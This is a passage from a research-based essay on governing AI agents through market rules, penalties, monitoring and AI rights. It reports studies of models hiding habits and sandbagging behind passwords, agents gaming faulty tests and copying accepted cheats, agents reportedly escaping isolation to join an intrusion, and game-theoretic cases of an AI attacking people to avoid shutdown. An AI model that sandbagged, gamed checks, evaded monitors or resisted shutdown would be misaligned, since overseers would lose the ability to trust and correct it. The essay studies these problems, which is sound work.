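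Suppose the fund used a detector with the second pair of rates to screen 100,000 agents, 100 of which would leak the fund's records. The detector would catch about 57 of the leakers and wrongly flag about 2,000 harmless agents. If the fund replaced every flagged agent with a fixed investment of $500,000, the false alarms would add about 0.001 to its expected loss, while catching the leakers would reduce it by about 0.057. Even this poor detector would be worth about 30 times as much as perfect inspection was in the original example. But a long-running agent takes many turns, so false alarms could be far more common in practice.

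A probe can also fail completely in a new setting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites research in which probes' average AUROC fell to 37.6%, worse than guessing, on models further trained with reinforcement learning. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on cases where the model followed instructions scored near zero on some tests, meaning they ranked lies and truths almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive cases scored 100% at the network's final layer. The information was still in the network, but a governor who had trained the probe on the wrong examples would have misread it.

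Auditing a whole model is harder than checking one statement. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny them. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model, and was allowed ten guesses, identified its habit 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without inspecting the model's internals. It used a second model to write many openings for the audited model to continue.

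Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models but made almost no difference on models trained on examples of the habit. One tool, meant to steer the models' activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The results were poor partly because the investigator sometimes ignored useful evidence or couldn't separate it from noise.

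*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested inspection against people trying to defeat it. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another had 160 hours of work to find those two. The second team caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless quirks the first team had added, such as double negatives. When the second team could also train the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

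But the sandbagging models performed at full strength after the team trained them on a single correct answer to a test question. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement after training didn't reliably identify sandbaggers. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, though, the fund needs to know what each agent can do, not who sandbagged. Training that reliably revealed this would make testing useful again, even if more capable agents were more biased. However, the sandbagging models had learned to underperform unless they received a password, and a model that sandbagged to protect its own goals might be harder to correct.

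Governors may also have less to inspect in future. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. To use probes, outsiders also need access to a model's activations. The AI evaluator Apollo Research (2026) notes that several leading companies have given some outside evaluators access before release, but voluntarily.

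## Does the argument hold for AI agents?

If AI models become harder to inspect, controlling them will depend more on outside rules. Researchers have proposed using methods borrowed from markets to govern all kinds of AI agents, not only those that trade. These methods suit today's agents fairly well when an identifiable owner runs them on a platform that can cut them off. They would work much less well for far more capable agents, which might not be deterred by fines, might do irreversible harm, or might become more powerful than whoever enforces the rules.

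### Markets built for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. For example, if two personal assistants wanted the same hotel room, one could pay the other to give it up. They call a network of such markets a sandbox economy and ask how permeable it should be, meaning how easily trouble inside can spread to the ordinary economy. A flash crash in a fully sealed market would do little damage outside, but such a market would be useless because agents couldn't use it to book a real hotel room. A separate currency for agents, with supervised exchange into ordinary money, would be a partial barrier. But no single company can impose one on the whole agent economy, since agents elsewhere would keep trading as before.

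The same Google DeepMind team set out a detailed plan in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialized agents. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, producing a report that none could have written alone. Testing each agent separately could miss what the network can do.

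Under the plan, every agent and any agents it helped to create would have an unforgeable digital identity tied to a legally identified owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Fees would cover harm to others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay more than one that added something new, because the clutter makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone.

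Circuit breakers would work in stages, from slowing particular agents or raising their fees to pausing all non-essential activity. They would respond to signs such as a jump in transactions between agents or one group taking most of the computing power. They would therefore be better targeted than a stock market halt based on price alone, but somebody would have to choose the thresholds without a history of agent crashes to learn from.

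Tomašev and colleagues describe this approach as regulating visible interactions instead of opaque thinking. But market design is only one of four layers of their plan. Agents would also have to meet safety standards before entering the market, including being aligned with human intentions and making decisions an auditor can follow, so the plan still involves inspection. They also warn that safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, and that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions.

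*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) focuses on the "market core", the rules for how orders enter, take priority and match. The paper proposes writing these rules in a formal language so that computer scientists can prove what a market will do. A proof might establish that every trade follows the priority rules, whatever kind of agent sent the orders. It could not rule out sniping or manipulation in the same way, because those depend on what agents learn to do within the rules. The paper argues a position and reports no experiments.

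### Penalties that ignore the agent's thoughts

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who tested escalating fines on colluding pricing agents, argue in a companion paper that training can't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn a goal its developers did not intend and ignore instructions that conflict with it. They therefore propose keeping the rules outside the agent, in a public document that lists the banned actions and their penalties. A program like the one in the pricing experiment would enforce these rules, and regulators could check them without seeing any company's model.

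The theory applies Becker's condition and assumes that the program catches every violation, so a sanction only has to exceed what the agent would gain by breaking the rule. The theory is also meant to work whatever the agent's goals are, but a fine deters an agent only if losing the money sets those goals back. One of the paper's own examples illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Anyone who had watched the training might have thought that the agent's goal was to collect coins, but threatening to take its coins away would have had no effect.

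Human institutions also rely on conscience and reputation, which AI agents may lack. According to the companion paper, this makes formal penalties more important. But it also makes them less reliable, because conscience restrains many people where a rule has a gap or a fine is too small, and an agent without a conscience would have no reason to hold back in those cases.

The two programmes differ on how much agents should know about enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would publish what triggers each penalty, so that agents can predict the consequences of their actions. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring to make it harder to game. A compromise would be to publish the penalties but not the exact thresholds, though an honest agent might then avoid harmless actions because it couldn't tell where the thresholds were.

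In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) points out that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which weakens both reputation and sanctions. A suspension has little effect if the same model returns an hour later under another name. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organizations that run the agents accountable, and keep records of what each agent did and which model it used.

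Törnberg applies this to scientific publishing, where AI agents could produce papers much faster than anyone could check. Operators would earn credits by reviewing other papers and spend them to submit their own. Like the payments to market makers, credits reward a proxy, so agents might write many shallow reviews. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews and also proposes testing such rules on matched populations of agents, an experiment a stock exchange can seldom run with real traders.

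### How cheating spread among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents respond to one another's violations. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems. Usually, one of the tests for each problem was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions banned agents from writing code just to satisfy a test and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

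Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, and an automatic check marked that code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate. This cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

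These results count against any rule that relies on punishing one offender to deter others, but they do not show that penalties fail when they fall on the agent itself. The audit line described a penalty for a teammate. The automatic check also rejected honest code, which failed the faulty test, so an agent that copied a rejected cheat risked no worse a label than it would have got for honest work. In the pricing experiment, where the agents themselves paid the fines, collusion fell sharply.

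A rejected cheat also showed other agents how to pass the test, much as imitators can learn a scheme from the public case against a manipulator. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Warnings from honest teammates helped most if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheat does not always spread.

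The model mattered as much as the rules. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The models that cheated had the same instructions and saw the same kind of record, so the difference came from the model, perhaps from how Anthropic trained it. A governor who looked only at the rules would have missed this difference. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and studied only programming problems, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

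### Trading firms and AI agents compared

The argument for external governance works well for trading firms because they meet, at least roughly, six conditions that AI agents may not.

| Condition | Trading firm | Today's AI agents | Far more capable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known motive | Yes, profit | Partly | Unknown |
| Legal owner who can be fined | Yes | Usually | Only if an owner still controls them |
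| Capital at stake | Yes, up to the firm's worth | The owner's, often too little | Too little for the worst harm |
| Venue it cannot avoid | Mostly | Only on closed platforms | Doubtful |
| Bounded, reversible harm | Mostly | Depends on their access | No |
| Governor with more power | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

A regulator knows roughly how a trading firm will respond to a fine, because the firm's owners want profit. Today's AI agents usually pursue the task in their instructions, and the pricing agents responded to fines much as a firm would. But the programming agents responded strongly to a label that had no financial consequences, which a theory based on profit would not have predicted.

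A governor might not know the goal of a far more capable agent, but could still threaten to take away something that nearly every goal requires, such as computing power. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more resources. The governor still wouldn't know how much to take away, and the threat would fail if the agent cared only about finishing today's task.

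Almost every AI agent today is run by a person or company that can correct it or switch it off after being fined. But someone who runs a downloaded model anonymously may be as hard to trace as the owner of a blockchain account. If a far more capable agent escaped its owner's control, fining the owner would no longer change what the agent did.

The judgment-proof problem is also worse for small owners. Knight Capital could absorb much of its loss, but a Robinhood customer may have only a few thousand dollars in an agent's account. A deposit can fix this when the possible harm is small and known, but nobody could deposit enough to cover a catastrophe.

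A firm that wants to trade a listed share has to use a regulated venue or broker, but an agent with open internet access can often reach the same result another way. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to work in isolation during tests in July 2026 but found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

An exchange can cap a trader's position and cancel a mistaken trade. An agent's owner can limit its spending and restore a file it has deleted, but can't take back client records once the agent has leaked them. The harm from today's agents therefore depends mainly on what their owners let them access. A far more capable agent might design a weapon or disable essential services, and fines or refunds couldn't reverse the resulting deaths.

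Governors can still disconnect an agent or shut down the computers it runs on. If they lost that ability, the other five conditions would lose much of their value, because a governor must be able to collect the fine or close the venue.

### What if the governor becomes weaker?

Robin Hanson's case for law-abiding robots assumes that the law will remain effective. Carlsmith objects that Hanson takes this too much for granted. Laws against theft and murder restrain strong and clever people because the police are stronger. If AIs had most of the ability to use force, it is unclear who would make them obey.

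In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that AIs need not act as a single group. Clever people could in principle band together and overpower everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests. If AIs were as divided as people are, some might help enforce the law against others. Another reader doubted that this would help people much unless many of the AIs were reliably aligned with humans.

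Evidence from today's agents gives some support to the second reader. In the pricing experiment, pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical pairs, so variety alone did not prevent collusion. AIs might also enforce property rights among themselves but not for people.

Governance can weaken even if no AI agent breaks a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Pay accounts for about 60% of US GDP. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, as some states now fund themselves from oil, and would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies could also spend those profits on influencing the rules for AI. The public might then lose its say over what the rules are for, even if each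 fee or limit still worked as written.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that this scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing can organize against it, and societies have often changed the course of a technology. Jedlička draws on a historian of war's point that a new technology creates options, but people decide whether to take them.

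This makes an unopposed slide less likely, but it does not show that opposition would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken strikes and protests, because employers would no longer need the strikers and governments could use AI to predict and stop unrest. Jedlička's reply is therefore more convincing for the near future, when employers and governments still depend on people.

### Giving AI agents something to lose

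*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Its argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. The paper describes a hypothetical capable AI whose goals conflict with people's. People can attack the AI by shutting it down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI can attack people by trying to take power from them permanently.

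| | People attack | People leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

A right not to be deleted would help only under some assumptions. In one version of the model, people can still exploit an AI that has this right, but the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying them, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. If obeying were worth only 900, the AI would fight. People might also withdraw the right later, and an AI would have little reason to rely on the right if it expected this.

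Contracts can do more because both sides gain from trade. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Suppose such deals would earn it an extra 100 a year forever. At an interest rate of 5%, that is worth 2,000 today, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,000. A successful attack on people who had left it alone would also be worth 5,000, so if the deals earned any more, the AI would prefer peace.

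That holds only if the AI expects people to keep the peace too. If it expects an attack, it still gains 1,000 by fighting back, compared with zero if it does nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their model allows either peace or conflict, and argue that granting the rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

If AIs owned property, courts could also fine them directly and match the penalty to the offence. An AI with its own money would therefore meet the condition of having capital at stake, though the harm it caused could exceed what it owned. Salib and Goldstein would base some penalties on how much a violation helps an AI gain power, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

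Rights do less to solve the problem of unequal power. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than that. If the AI would instead win 95% of the time and the war would destroy only 2%, the AI could expect 0.95 × 98% = 93.1% from fighting. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but people could get at most 6.9%.

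Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trading with them. The rights might even help an AI reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence. To enforce this, regulators might require an AI to log its computing use and hand over copies of its weights, which would bring back inspection for the agents that most need governing.

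Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict that would otherwise come immediately. That follows from the payoffs in their model, which make attack the best choice for an AI without rights. If such an AI would in fact have obeyed, giving it wealth would create a new danger. They acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to resolve.

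*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist. It considers whether a superintelligent AI would keep to such an agreement once it no longer had to, and argues that the AI would still want protection from other AIs. But courts would lose their strongest penalty if nobody could take away an AI's weights or essential computing power.

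Some experts worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that legal systems already balance conflicting human rights and could balance an AI's rights against public safety. It adds that an AI may cooperate less if people can delete it whenever they like. A legal process takes time, so it would need an emergency procedure for an AI that could do serious harm before a court ruled.
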